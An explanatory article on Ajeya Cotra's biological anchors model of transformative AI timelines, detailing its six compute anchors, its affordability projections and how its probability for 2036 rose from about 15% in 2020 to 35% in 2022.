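# How much probability the biological anchors model gave to transformative AI by 2036, in 2020 and in 2022

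## What the model calculates and what its 2036 figure means

The biological anchors model forecasts when transformative AI (TAI) will arrive. TAI means AI whose effect on the world is at least as large as that of the Industrial Revolution. Ajeya Cotra developed the model at Open Philanthropy (since renamed Coefficient Giving), a grant-making organisation that funds work on the risks of advanced AI, among other causes. She had no TAI system to measure, so she estimated how much computation it would take to train one from biological quantities, such as the computation in a human brain, in a person's growth to adulthood, and in the whole history of animal evolution. She then estimated when somebody could afford that much computation. Cotra put the probability of TAI by 2036 at about 15% in 2020 and about 35% in August 2022.

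### The draft report and its forerunners

*Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020) is a four-part report of more than 200 pages, including appendices, with Python notebooks and spreadsheets that do the arithmetic. Cotra did most of the work between May 2019 and July 2020. The report grew out of discussions with two technical advisors, Dario Amodei, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, and the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. Cotra states that her advisors do not necessarily share her conclusions and that the conclusions do not represent Open Philanthropy's institutional view.

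Cotra posted the report on 18 September 2020 on LessWrong, an online forum with a long-standing interest in AI risk. In *Draft report on AI timelines*, Cotra (2020) said that she had worked mostly on the structure of the framework, that the particular estimates were "very much in flux", and that there might well be errors. She asked readers not to share the key graphics on social media. The draft still became influential, and by 2022 the research organisation Epoch AI had reported, anecdotally, that the draft's results were already informing work in AI governance.

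The idea of forecasting AI from the human brain's computing power predates Cotra's report. In a 2021 interview with the podcast host Daniel Filan, she traced it to the 1990s and to writers such as Marvin Minsky and Ray Kurzweil. They estimated the brain's computing power, extrapolated the falling price of hardware, and expected human-level AI once a machine that powerful cost perhaps $1,000 or $10,000. Their forecasts tended to fall between 2010 and 2030. Cotra thinks they were too early because they counted only the cost of the machine. Someone who owns a computer powerful enough to run a brain still has to find the program that makes it behave like one. Machine learning finds that program through training, a long process of trial and error in which the system adjusts itself until it performs well. Her report tries to estimate the cost of that training.

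### Why 2036

In 2016 Holden Karnofsky, who then led Open Philanthropy, claimed that TAI had at least a 10% chance of arriving within 20 years. Open Philanthropy has since restated this as at least 10% by 2036, and Cotra used that year to check the claim. She admitted to Filan that the exact deadline was a little arbitrary. A separate Open Philanthropy report also gives a probability by 2036, based on the record of failures so far to develop human-level AI rather than on biology.

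The threshold mattered because Open Philanthropy's funding depended on it. Karnofsky wrote in *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* that if he thought the probability of TAI within 20 years was negligible, the cause would still merit attention, but Open Philanthropy would not be giving it such high priority. Cotra told Filan that a decent case for TAI within 10 to 20 years is a reason to spend more on AI risk, and to spend it on specific bets, because a funder can guess which institutions will build the technology and roughly what kind of system they will build. If TAI had not seemed plausible in the next 30 years, the organisation would have leaned towards slow, broad projects, such as work with high-school students, and would have had less to ask of today's machine learning researchers.

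Cotra's report tested a belief in the shorter horizon that her employer, Open Philanthropy, was already acting on before she finished. Its 15% estimate was above Karnofsky's threshold, but not far above it.

### What counts as transformative

Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, defined TAI by comparison with the agricultural and industrial revolutions. Cotra quantified this as a tenfold increase in the growth rate of the world economy, which would then double about every two and a half years instead of about every 25. Open Philanthropy's *Could advanced AI drive explosive economic growth* gives her working definition as growth in world output of roughly 20–30% a year. Even at 20%, the economy would more than double in four years. An AI system could put many people out of work, or make its owner very rich, and still fall well short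 of this standard.

The definition deliberately leaves open what the AI looks like, so nobody has to settle whether a machine has feelings, or whether one program or thousands of them do the work. Cotra conceded to Filan that this makes the definition vague, which is a problem because nobody can estimate the cost of training an unspecified system. She therefore forecasts a stand-in, the transformative model, which is a single trained model that would have an effect on that scale if many copies of it were run. An example would be a model built the way GPT-3 was, but far more capable and used everywhere.

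To decide how capable a transformative model must be, Cotra starts from a virtual human, a system that could do whatever a remote worker does, about as well, as fast and as cheaply. She assumes that such a system would be transformative. Matching it may not be necessary, since a transformative model could beat people at some tasks, have gaps in others, and be somewhat less capable overall, but she thinks anything far below the virtual human would fall short. If the target is close to human ability, then the brain is an existing example of about the right power, and one can ask how much computation went into producing it.

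Computation is measured in FLOP. One FLOP is a single arithmetic operation, such as adding or multiplying two numbers. Training computation is a total, in FLOP, while hardware speed is a rate, in FLOP per second. GPT-3 took about 10^23 FLOP to train, according to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors*. A machine running at 10^15 FLOP per second, Cotra's central estimate for the human brain, would take about three years to perform that many operations. The quantities in her report differ so widely that they are easiest to compare in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten.

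### Two halves and a formula

In the first half of the model, Cotra estimates the training requirement, which is the number of FLOP it would take to train a transformative model with the methods of 2020. Her estimate is a probability distribution built from six anchors, each a hypothesis that ties the requirement to a biological quantity.

- The lifetime anchor uses the computation a brain performs between birth and the age of 32.
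- The evolution anchor uses the computation performed by nervous systems since the first neurons.
- The genome anchor combines the brain's processing speed with the amount of information in the human genome.
- Three neural network anchors combine the brain's speed with the way training costs grow in existing AI systems. They differ in the effective horizon length, which is how much data it takes to tell whether a change to the model helped or hurt. Cotra measures that data in subjective seconds, one subjective second being the time a model takes to process as much data as a human processes in one second.

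According to Epoch AI, the medians range from about 10^28 FLOP for the lifetime anchor to about 10^41 for the evolution anchor. Cotra told Filan that the combined distribution spans about 22 orders of magnitude.

The second half of the model estimates affordable computation, which is the number of FLOP developers could buy for the largest training run in a given year. This number grows when developers spend more and when computation gets cheaper. Better algorithms also help by reducing the number of FLOP that training requires. Cotra projects all three as trends. Karnofsky writes in *Forecasting transformative AI*, an account for lay readers, that training a model ten times the size of a human brain on the hardest and slowest tasks would have cost something like a million trillion dollars in 2021, far more than all the wealth in the world. On Cotra's projections, falling costs and growing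 budgets eventually make such training affordable.

For any year t, the model combines the two halves as follows:

**P(t) = Σᵢ wᵢ × Pr(Rᵢ(t) ≤ C(t))**

Here the weight wᵢ is the probability Cotra gives to anchor i being the right one. Rᵢ(t) is the training requirement under that anchor, after the improvements in algorithms expected by year t, and C(t) is the computation affordable in that year. The model multiplies each anchor's weight by the probability that the affordable computation meets the requirement, then adds up the results. The weights add up to 90%. Cotra reserves the other 10% for the possibility that the true requirement is far higher than under any of the anchors, and this adds nothing to the sum.

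As an invented example, suppose the model had two anchors, one with a low compute requirement and a weight of 40%, and one with a high compute requirement and a weight of 50%. By some early year, the low requirement has a 50% chance of being affordable and the high one a 2% chance. The total probability is then 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.02, or 21%. The anchor with the low requirement contributes 20 of those 21 percentage points, despite its smaller weight.

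Cotra's formula treats the anchors as rival hypotheses, so an early date keeps whatever weight is given to the anchors that require little compute, however much the others require. Averaging the anchors would instead give a single middling requirement, which might be unaffordable for decades.

### Affordable computation is not yet TAI

Strictly, the formula gives the probability that somebody could pay for the training run. Rose Hadshar, writing with the Forecasting Research Institute, describes it similarly, as the probability that the required computation is attainable in a given year. Karnofsky says readers can treat the curve "roughly" as the probability of TAI itself, and adds that the report contains more nuance.

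There are reasons to treat computing power as the scarce input. Epoch AI points out that many successful AI methods were decades old before researchers had the computing power to make them competitive, and that larger training runs have brought fairly regular gains. But a developer also needs researchers, experiments, data, and some way to give the system an enormous number of tries at the tasks that matter. Karnofsky allows that providing those tries may turn out to be prohibitively difficult. The report also does not model regulation or any other outside event that might interrupt research.

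Other considerations point to an earlier date. Training one enormous model is a brute-force approach, and Cotra told Filan that a collection of specialised models, perhaps with some conventional programming, could transform the economy before any single model could. For this reason, Epoch AI suggests that the date when training such a model becomes affordable might be a "soft upper bound" on the date of TAI.

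One reader, commenting under *Draft report on AI timelines*, argued that the framework can account for the concern about data. Anyone who thinks data is the bottleneck can raise the training requirement and replace the trend in algorithms with a trend in data collection. The framework does allow this, but the concern still applies to the published numbers, which Cotra produced without any such adjustment.

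Cotra expects the model to give too much probability to the near future, because of unforeseen bottlenecks, and too little to the distant future, because researchers will probably have found routes other than scaling up the methods of 2020 by then. Karnofsky expects the model's estimates to be too early for the next few years, too late for more than 50 years out, and most useful in between. From the standpoint of 2020, the year 2036 is towards the near end of that middle range.

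### The spreadsheet and the forecaster

The model output is the probability the spreadsheet computes, which can differ from Cotra's stated forecast, the probability she says she believes. In 2020 the two were close. Her best-guess spreadsheet gives about 17% by 2036, and she stated about 15%. Epoch AI notes that she also rounded a computed median of 2052 to 2050 to avoid suggesting too much precision. She later described the 2020 estimates as roughly close to her overall view at the time. She added that she would have given meaningfully different numbers on another day or with the question framed differently, so the two-point gap means very little.

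Cotra reached her 2022 forecast of 35% by judgment, weighing what she had learned since 2020. She did not rerun the spreadsheet, so nobody can reproduce the 35% by changing one cell. Comparing it with the 15% from 2020 is still fair, because that figure was also close to what she believed.

Critics have also confused the model's computation estimates with an all-things-considered forecast. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky attacked the method in 2021. Karnofsky replied in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* that most of the critique was aimed at assumptions the report does not make, including some about how its computation estimates relate to such a forecast.

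### By 2036, not in 2036

Both headline figures are cumulative, so a probability of 15% by 2036 covers every year up to and including 2036. That averages a little under one percentage point a year from 2020, but the model's yearly probability is higher in the later years. Its output is about 8% before 2030 and about 17% by 2036, so the last six years hold more probability than the decade before them. On those numbers, someone who reached 2030 without seeing TAI, and who had learned nothing else, would put the probability of TAI by 2036 at about 10%.

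The cumulative probability by 2036, or early probability for short, is the lower tail of the forecast and is hard to infer from the median. Two forecasters can both have a median of 2050 while one gives a 5% chance by 2036 and the other gives 25%, because the second spreads the probability more widely around the median. A funder applying Karnofsky's threshold would set different budgets under those two forecasts.

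Cotra's 2020 forecast covered sixteen years, while her 2022 forecast covered only the remaining fourteen, because two years had passed without TAI. If she had learned nothing else in that time, her probability of TAI by 2036 would have fallen slightly.

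## The training computation each anchor requires

Five of the six anchors start from the processing speed of a human brain, while the evolution anchor starts from the far lower speed of a worm's nervous system. The median training requirements below come from Cotra's report and Epoch AI's summary of it. The two sources differ on three of the six anchors, by at most a factor of ten, and Cotra's figures take precedence.

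| Anchor | Median in Cotra's report (FLOP) | Median in Epoch AI's summary (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10^28 | 10^28 |
| Neural network, short horizon | 10^31 | 10^32 |
| Genome | 3 × 10^33 | 10^33 |
| Neural network, medium horizon | 3 × 10^34 | 3 × 10^34 |
| Neural network, long horizon | 10^38 | 10^37 |
| Evolution | 10^41 | 10^41 |

### From the brain to the model

Cotra took her figure for the brain's computing speed from a report by her colleague Joe Carlsmith on what hardware could run the brain's "software" at human speed, if anybody had that software. A brain has roughly 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, the junctions between nerve cells that carry signals. Each fires about once a second, and Cotra told Filan that each firing counts as 1 to 10 FLOP. Multiplying these gives about 10^15 FLOP per second. This estimate leaves out whatever happens inside the nerve cells. Synapses outnumber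 nerve cells by about a thousand to one, so each cell would have to do more than a thousand times the work of a synapse for cells to dominate the total.

Many people think this is too simple, and that a brain so impressive and poorly understood must do more computation than this counts. Carlsmith examined many of the places where the extra computation might occur and judged most of them not very plausible. Cotra accepts his conclusion but allows a couple of orders of magnitude of uncertainty around the central figure.

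A transformative model may need more or less computation per second than the brain. If engineers were as good as evolution, Cotra would subtract one order of magnitude from the brain's figure, because the model could do without some of what a brain does. But engineers are usually worse, so she then adds a couple of orders of magnitude. An eye, for example, has many more megapixels than a camera, in a smaller package that takes far less energy to make. Solar panels convert sunlight more efficiently than leaves do, but they cost far more to manufacture. Her final estimate is ten times the brain's figure, or about 10^16 FLOP per subjective second, which she uses for the genome anchor and the three neural network anchors.

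### A human lifetime

For the lifetime anchor, Cotra multiplies the brain's 10^15 FLOP per second by a billion seconds, or about 32 years. The product is 10^24 FLOP, only about ten times the computation DeepMind used in 2019 to train AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game StarCraft.

She then multiplies the figure by 1,000, an amount she calls somewhat arbitrary, though she has reasons for a large increase. Machine learning systems need far more experience than people do. A person would take about 3,000 years to read the text that OpenAI used to train GPT-3, and AlphaStar played the equivalent of 400,000 years of StarCraft, yet neither system was transformative. Babies are also born with abilities that evolved, such as an intuitive grasp of faces, physics and the structure of language, which a developer would have to build in or train.

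Cotra's other reason comes from Paul Christiano, one of her advisors, who compared human technologies with their natural counterparts. The artificial versions tended to be one to three orders of magnitude worse in energy consumption, but three to five orders worse in manufacturing cost. Running a brain is like consuming energy, and raising one from infancy is like manufacturing, so the lifetime figure needs the larger correction.

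That puts the median at 10^27 FLOP. Cotra then makes a second adjustment, which she applies to all six anchors. AlphaStar took about 10^23 FLOP and cost around $1 million to train. She argues that if that much computation were enough for a transformative model, some company would already have trained one, or at least built something with a massive economic effect. She therefore gives no probability to requirements below 10^23. Requirements above 10^27 keep all their probability, and those in between keep a share that rises steadily with each order of magnitude, so a requirement of 10^25 keeps half. This removes about 30% of the lifetime anchor's distribution and raises its median to 10^28.

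Even after the cut, Cotra considers the anchor unlikely. It would mean that AI companies had badly mispriced their own research, and that somebody could raise world economic growth from about 3% a year to about 30% with no intermediate stage. She sees two ways it could still be right. A model far smaller than the brain might be enough, running at perhaps 10^11 or 10^12 FLOP per subjective second and learning from a few seconds of data at a time, though she thinks this would require designs much more efficient than the brain's. Or researchers might quickly find a way for a brain-sized model to learn from far less data than existing systems need, though she knows of no plausible way to do this.

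### The neural network formula

For the three neural network anchors, Cotra does not count any computation that took place in nature. She asks what it would cost to train a brain-like model in the way that developers trained neural networks in 2020, and calculates

**Training FLOP = F × H × D**

F is the model's speed in FLOP per subjective second, and H is the effective horizon length in subjective seconds. D is the number of data points needed for training, each one horizon long. Multiplying H by D gives the length of training in subjective seconds, and multiplying that by F gives the training computation in FLOP.

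D depends on the number of parameters, the values in a network that training adjusts. In ordinary networks, each parameter accounts for between 1 and 100 FLOP every time the network processes an input. Cotra thinks a model working at human speed needs to process between 0.1 and 10 inputs a second. People speak about 2.5 words a second and react to events in about a quarter of a second, so a model that handled a few words or actions each second could keep up with them. Combining the ranges gives between 0.1 and 1,000 FLOP per parameter per second. She settles on about 30. A model running at 10^16 FLOP per subjective second would then have roughly 3 × 10^14 parameters, which is close to the number of synapses in the brain.

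Cotra estimates that the number of data points grows as the number of parameters to the power 0.8:

**D = K × P^0.8**

P is the number of parameters and K is a constant. A model with ten times as many parameters needs about 6.3 times as many data points. It also performs ten times as many operations in each subjective second, so its training costs about 63 times as much. An error of one order of magnitude in the size of the model therefore becomes an error of nearly two in the training requirement. (A scaling law published in 2022 made data grow in direct proportion to parameters, which, as Jacob Hilton commented under a post by nostalgebraist (2022), *[Link] Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, would mean ten times more computation for a model 100,000 times larger than existing ones.)

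The short-horizon anchor covers horizons from 1 to 1,000 subjective seconds, with a median of about 32 seconds. Its median requirement corresponds to roughly 2.2 × 10^13 data points:

**10^16 × 32 × 2.2 × 10^13 ≈ 7 × 10^30**

This rounds to 10^31 FLOP. The match is looser than it looks, because the number of data points is uncertain. In a worked example elsewhere in the report, Cotra sets K at 1,700. For a model with 3 × 10^14 parameters, that would give about 6.5 × 10^14 data points and a total near 2 × 10^32 FLOP. Her published medians come from distributions in which K, the exponent and the other inputs all vary, so multiplying central values only roughly reproduces them.

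Only H changes for the medium and long horizons. The medium range runs from 1,000 to a million subjective seconds (17 minutes to a week and a half). Its median of 8.8 hours is a thousand times the short-horizon median, so it adds three orders of magnitude to the requirement. The long range runs from a million to a billion subjective seconds (about 32 years), and its median of about a year adds three more. Epoch AI's summary gives the same starting point of a million seconds. Cotra's text starts the long range at 8.8 hours, but this must be a slip, because a median of one year fits only a range that starts at a million seconds.

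The thousandfold steps also help explain why the published medians differ. Both documents put the medium horizon at 3 × 10^34 FLOP. A thousandfold step down gives 3 × 10^31 for the short horizon, and a thousandfold step up gives 3 × 10^37 for the long one. Each is about halfway between two powers of ten on a logarithmic scale. Cotra gives 10^31 and 10^38, while Epoch AI gives 10^32 and 10^37, so they probably rounded in opposite directions.

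### Seconds or years

A horizon of 32 years is a billion times as long as a horizon of one second, and Cotra calls the horizon length her biggest source of uncertainty. She considers any length from one subjective second to several subjective years plausible.

The horizon depends on the task. If a model answers true-or-false questions about a sentence, one sentence may be enough to tell whether a change improved the model. For a model that handles customer service calls, the horizon is at most the length of a call. Cotra expects it to be much shorter, since most of the training would go into producing sensible English, which can be judged from a few words. OpenAI's system for the video game Dota 2 reached strong play with a horizon of about two minutes, although a typical game lasts about 20 minutes. It won despite mediocre strategy because it was so good at fast combat.

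Plenty of useful work has short horizons. Cotra's examples include telemarketing, booking appointments, finding errors in code and repetitive factory work. Her case for a long horizon is that a single model able to speed up the growth of the whole economy tenfold would have to learn unfamiliar skills about as efficiently as a person does, whether to take over jobs across the economy or to do original science. Models trained by the standard method learn far less efficiently. AlphaStar needed hundreds of thousands of years of practice, compared with a few years for a professional video game player.

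Cotra doubts that researchers could write a learning procedure by hand that came close to human efficiency. She expects them to use meta-learning, in which the standard method produces a model that has its own, better way of learning. But comparing how well two models learn requires giving both something to learn and waiting. Evolution shaped animals' ability to learn over generations lasting months or years, and Cotra's default guess is that each trial would have to last about that long.

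She tried the argument on a smaller problem, a model that learns an unfamiliar video game as quickly as a person does. She assumed a horizon of one subjective hour and a model bigger than a bee's brain but smaller than a mouse's, with about 3 billion parameters. Her formula gives about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, which would have cost around $200 million in 2020. If these numbers are right, it is unsurprising that nobody had built such a model by then, because it would not have been worth the money. Its absence is compatible with long horizons but does little to confirm them.

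There are several ways the horizon might turn out shorter:

- People can reward behaviour that they expect to pay off later. Small children brush their teeth for immediate approval, long before they see any benefit to their teeth.
- A long decision may break down into short steps of reasoning, which a model can learn one at a time.
- Skills learned on small problems may carry over to large ones, as the rules of arithmetic do.
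- The long-range part of a task may be simple enough to learn from a few examples, leaving most of the training to short ones.

No one knows how skills with different horizons would combine. Cotra tried a simple model in which a fixed share of the training data goes to the shortest skills, the same share of the remainder goes to the next shortest, and so on up to skills that take 32 years to play out. The effective horizon is 4.4 subjective years if the share is 20% and 15 minutes if it is 80%. The training requirement therefore varies by about five orders of magnitude depending on this share, which is poorly known.

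Cotra began her investigation leaning towards long horizons and finished it very uncertain. She found that different intuitions about horizon length explained much of the disagreement over timelines among the people she talked to. Better data on how training scales would not necessarily settle the question. *Revisiting the Horizon Length Hypothesis* argues that the horizon multiplier is hard to estimate even if the number of data points grows in direct proportion to parameters. One can estimate it by fitting a trend to the task in question or by reasoning about the task's nature. In 2020 nobody had trained models on a transformative task, so Cotra had no trend to fit and had to rely on reasoning.

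### The genome

The genome anchor uses the same formula with far fewer parameters. The human genome holds about 750 megabytes of information, and Cotra sets the number of parameters equal to the number of bytes, 7.5 × 10^8. GPT-3 had more than 200 times as many. The rationale is that evolution searched through compact genomes that build brains, rather than through all possible brains, and human researchers might be able to do something similar.

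The genome anchor's model is compact, but its median training requirement is higher than the short-horizon network's. It still runs at 10^16 FLOP per subjective second, so each parameter takes part in millions of operations every second. Cotra also gives it only long horizons, from 1 to 32 subjective years, with an average of about 5. Evolution selects genomes by whether the animal survives and reproduces, which takes most of a life to determine. Epoch AI explains that this sparse feedback is why the anchor has no short-horizon or medium-horizon versions.

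Going from 3 × 10^14 parameters to 7.5 × 10^8 cuts the number of data points by a factor of about 30,000, but each data point lasts 5 years instead of 32 seconds, about 5 million times longer. The requirement is therefore roughly 160 times the short-horizon network's 10^31 FLOP, or a little under 2 × 10^33 FLOP, which is between the two published medians.

Cotra is sceptical that researchers could soon design a network that works like a genome. They would have to learn how genes code for brain growth or invent something as effective without that knowledge, and she doubts that the usual training methods could search such a space. She finds another reading more convincing, in which an ordinary large network might learn most of what it needs from short examples, and the size of the genome is a hint about how many long ones it also needs.

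The video game example counts against both readings. Mice and humans have genomes of about the same size. If the genome set the number of data points, a mouse-like model that learned new games quickly would have cost only $2 million or $3 million to train in 2020. Researchers had tried and failed to build models that learn complex skills quickly, which Cotra treats as substantial evidence against the anchor.

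### The whole of evolution

The evolution anchor's count begins with the first neurons, which Cotra dates to about 600 million years ago, or roughly 10^16 seconds. She then needs to estimate how much computation was happening at a typical moment since then.

Most animals are tiny. Nematodes, a group of small worms, number between 10^20 and 10^22 today. Cotra assumes that an average ancestor computed about as much as a nematode, at 10^4 FLOP per second, and that about 10^21 such animals were alive at a time:

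**10^16 seconds × 10^21 animals × 10^4 FLOP per second = 10^41 FLOP**

Together, the worms contribute about 10^25 FLOP per second, slightly more than the roughly 7 × 10^24 from today's seven billion human brains. Small animals account for most of the total over evolutionary history because they have existed for a long time, while humans have been numerous for only a small fraction of it.

Cotra left the median at 10^41, although she saw reasons to lower it. Natural populations were as large as their environments could support, probably far larger than an efficient search for intelligence would need. Survival was also a noisy test of intelligence, and researchers could design less noisy ones. She kept 10^41 partly because she might have undercounted, for instance by ignoring the precursors of neurons, and partly because some machine learning researchers would expect the requirement to exceed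 even the evolutionary total. She calls this choice an "easy fudge", and she spent less time on this anchor than on any other.

### Is evolution an upper bound?

The evolution anchor is attractive to anyone who distrusts the anchors that require less computation. Evolution produced human intelligence, so repeating all of its computation ought to be enough to produce it again, which makes the anchor an upper bound. Karnofsky values the whole method for providing bounds like this, as the title of his post *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* indicates.

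Nuño Sempere, a forecaster, objected that Cotra had counted only the computation done by the animals' brains. Evolution also depended on the animals' environment, including terrain, weather, predators and prey. Anyone repeating the process on a computer would have to simulate at least some of that environment, so 10^41 FLOP might not be enough. Another reviewer, Jennifer Lin, added that the simulated animals would need the relevant parts of bodies, such as senses and limbs, for their surroundings to affect them, and that the simulation would have to allow as wide a range of possible brain designs as evolution did.

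Ahuja and Schmidt, in *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, collected these and other criticisms and recorded how far each would move the estimate. Sempere's own figures for the environment run from about 5 × 10^27 to at least 4 × 10^29 FLOP, which would not visibly change the anchor's 10^41. Simulating the whole Earth down to its molecules would raise the anchor to 10^60. Ege Erdil reached 10^45 by taking all the energy the Earth has received from the sun and calculating how many operations it could have powered at the lowest energy per operation that physics allows.

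Ahuja and Schmidt thought Erdil's conversion was too generous because nothing in nature computes as efficiently as it assumes. They got 6 × 10^40 FLOP using the efficiency of a human brain and 2 × 10^40 using that of the whole human body, both slightly below Cotra's figure. They had also planned to estimate the computation needed to simulate an environment, but after about 20 hours they decided they could not reliably improve on Sempere's numbers.

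A different objection is that evolution on Earth may, by luck, have produced intelligence unusually quickly, since intelligent observers can only look back on a history that produced them. Ahuja and Schmidt allow up to six more orders of magnitude of computation for this.

These arguments show that 10^41 FLOP is not a guaranteed ceiling. The 10^60 figure is the least persuasive, because nothing suggests that evolving intelligence requires simulating the world molecule by molecule. Erdil's figure includes all the sunlight that fell on the planet, most of which never powered a nervous system. But nobody has worked out the simplest world in which intelligence would evolve, so how much computation it would take to simulate one is unknown. Anyone who relies on the evolution anchor to argue that TAI is very likely by 2100 should therefore be less confident.

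The dispute over this anchor's size hardly matters for 2036. Cotra sometimes assumes that a dollar bought 10^17 FLOP in 2020, which she considers optimistic. At that price, $30 billion would have bought about 3 × 10^27 FLOP, more than 13 orders of magnitude short of 10^41. If the price of computation halves every two and a half years, it falls by less than two orders of magnitude in sixteen years. Better algorithms and bigger budgets help too, but they do not come close to closing the gap by 2036. Raising the anchor to 10^45 or 10^60 FLOP therefore only reduces a contribution that is already close to zero. A critic could still change the 2036 probability by making a separate argument, that this anchor deserves less weight and the anchors that require less computation deserve more.

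### The low end of each distribution

The early probability comes from the low end of these distributions, so their widths matter as well as their medians.

The lifetime and evolution distributions are both very wide, each with a standard deviation that Cotra puts at about five orders of magnitude. She gave the lifetime distribution a long tail towards higher requirements, in case a thousand lifetimes' worth of computation is too little, and the evolution distribution a long tail towards lower ones, because researchers may find shortcuts that evolution missed.

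The three neural network distributions are wide for several reasons. Within each, Cotra treats every tenfold range of horizon lengths as equally likely, so under the short-horizon anchor a horizon of 1 to 10 seconds is as likely as one of 100 to 1,000 seconds. Uncertainty about model size adds more width. Cotra allows about three orders of magnitude in either direction for how a transformative model compares with the brain. Because a smaller model also needs less data, a model three orders of magnitude smaller would cut the training requirement by more than five orders of magnitude. The genome distribution is narrower, mainly because the number of bytes in the genome is well known, unlike the brain's speed.

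Epoch AI's *Direct approach* describes this breadth as a key weakness of the method. Cotra's model has so many free variables that the range of possible training requirements is very broad. The criticism is fair, but narrowing the range would have required knowledge that nobody had in 2020, particularly about the horizon.

Cotra's cut at the low end affected only requirements below 10^27 FLOP, and it removed about 10% of the short-horizon distribution. At least a tenth of that distribution must therefore have been four or more orders of magnitude below its median before the cut. The medium-horizon, long-horizon, genome and evolution distributions each lost less than 5%.

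The lifetime anchor put the most probability on low training requirements. Its median was originally 10^27 FLOP, so half of its probability lay below that level. Cotra's correction removed 30 of those 50 percentage points. With the remaining 20 points out of 70, the corrected anchor still gave about a 29% probability to requirements that about $10 billion would have covered in 2020, at 10^17 FLOP per dollar.

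## When the required computation becomes affordable

Cotra's long-run projections for the price of computation, spending on the largest training run and progress in algorithms all begin in 2025. As Epoch AI explains, she expected training runs to grow very fast between 2020 and 2025 and more slowly afterwards, so she started from estimates of 2025 prices and spending.

According to *Transformative AI and Compute*, a review of the role of computation in forecasts like Cotra's, all three trends follow logistic curves. They grow at a nearly constant percentage rate at first and level off as they approach a ceiling. Most of the levelling off comes well after 2036, so simple doubling approximates them well until then.

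### The price of computation

Cotra assumed that a dollar would buy 4 × 10^17 FLOP in 2025 and that the price of computation would halve every 2.5 years after that. She based the starting value on the cost of renting a V100, a chip that many machine learning developers used at the time, for about $1 an hour. Chips rarely reach their full rated speed, so she counted only about a third of that speed.

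The price of computation had fallen much faster in the past. It fell by about twelve orders of magnitude over the previous 60 years, halving about every year and a half, whereas Cotra's projection levels off after a further fall of about six. Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* describes how Cotra weighed this history. The trend had slowed in recent years, and she thought those years were probably more informative because they reflected diminishing returns. But the faster trend had lasted a long time and had survived several changes of hardware, so she was reluctant to assume that the slow period would continue for several times as long as it already had.

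She also listed where the savings might come from over about 20 years:

| Source of savings | Factor |
|---|---|
| More efficient transistors | 3 |
| Chips designed for deep learning | 6 |
| Manufacturers spreading research costs over more years | 2 |
| Buyers spreading the purchase price over more years | 2 |
| Economies of scale and further specialisation | 2 |

Together these make computation about 144 times cheaper. The factor of six for chip design combines a factor of three from moving less data, since communication accounted for 70–80% of a chip's cost, and a factor of two from doing arithmetic with 8-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones. The factors in the last three rows multiply to eight, and they apply even if chips stop improving. When new chips no longer become obsolete within a few years, makers can sell the same design for longer and owners can keep using their chips.

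A price that halves every 2.5 years falls 256-fold in 20 years, so the listed savings account for all but a factor of nearly two of the projected drop. Cotra expected some help from technologies that were not yet practical, such as optical computing and three-dimensional circuits.

She had little confidence in these numbers. She had not interviewed hardware experts or read the semiconductor industry's forecasts, and she considered the price projection the part of her report most likely to be "knowably mistaken". The projection seemed fairly solid to her until about 2040 and much less certain after that. In 2022 she raised the starting value about tenfold.

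### Spending on the largest run

The most expensive training run in a published paper in 2020 was AlphaStar's, at about $1 million. Cotra projected that the largest run of 2025 would cost $1 billion. This thousandfold increase was consistent with the growth that OpenAI had reported in 2018, and companies such as Google could afford it. She thought several companies were excited enough about deep learning to spend a few hundred million dollars on experiments that would earn little revenue at first.

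The training costs of published models were also too low a starting point. Cotra guessed that some company had already spent $2–8 million on an unpublished model, perhaps for a product such as Google Translate. She thought it quite likely that somebody would complete a $20 million run by the end of 2020 and an $80 million run by the end of 2021. Her conservative forecast for 2025 was $300 million.

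For the years after 2025, Cotra worked backwards from what a company might spend in 2040 if it believed it could build a transformative model. The leading technology companies each held roughly $50–100 billion in cash, and their market values were about ten times as high. She thought such a company could borrow up to half its market value, or hundreds of billions of dollars. A whole project might cost two to ten times as much as the computation for its final training run, because the company would also have to pay for salaries, data and many smaller experiments. That left about $100 billion for the final run in 2040.

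Sources disagree slightly on the resulting growth rate. Epoch AI says spending doubles every two years after 2025. Hadshar gives the same figure when explaining Cotra's reasoning, but lists 2.5 years as the model's input. Growth from $1 billion to $100 billion in 15 years requires a doubling about every 2.3 years. At the two-year rate in Cotra's stated argument, the largest run costs about $45 billion in 2036, compared with about $21 billion if spending doubles every 2.5 years.

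Spending cannot outgrow the economy forever, so Cotra capped it at 1% of the output of the world's largest economy, which she assumed would grow by 3% a year. Her precedents were the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme, which each took around 0.5% of American output for about four years. She allowed twice that share because she thought AI would be more valuable, economically and strategically. At that growth rate, 1% of American output would be more than $300 billion in 2036, so the cap has little effect on the probability of transformative AI by then.

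### Better algorithms

Cotra describes algorithmic progress with a halving time, the number of years the training requirement takes to fall by half. She sets a separate halving time for each anchor and caps the total improvement possible by 2100.

| Anchor | Halving time (years) | Largest total improvement (orders of magnitude) |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 3.5 | 2 |
| Neural network, short horizon | 3 | 2 |
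| Genome | 3 | 3 |
| Neural network, medium horizon | 2 | 3 |
| Neural network, long horizon | 2 | 4 |
| Evolution | 2 | 5 |

Progress is slowest for the lifetime anchor because it already assumes very efficient learning, which leaves little waste for researchers to remove. The evolution anchor has the most room for improvement because it assumes an enormously wasteful search.

The main evidence came from *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020), by Hernandez and Brown. They retrained a series of successful networks from 2012 to 2019, stopping each one once it matched the accuracy of AlexNet, a 2012 network that sorts photographs into categories. The 2019 network, EfficientNet B0, needed 44 times fewer FLOP than AlexNet. Across all six networks, the computation required had halved about every 16 months.

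Their paper also looked at commercial software for solving planning and scheduling problems. On fixed hardware, the time needed to solve a standard set of problems halved about every 13 months between 1996 and 2017. Grace's *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (2013) covered work done mostly before the rise of deep learning. Cotra did not examine it in detail, but Paul Christiano, who knew the results, told her that they implied halving times of 13 to 36 months.

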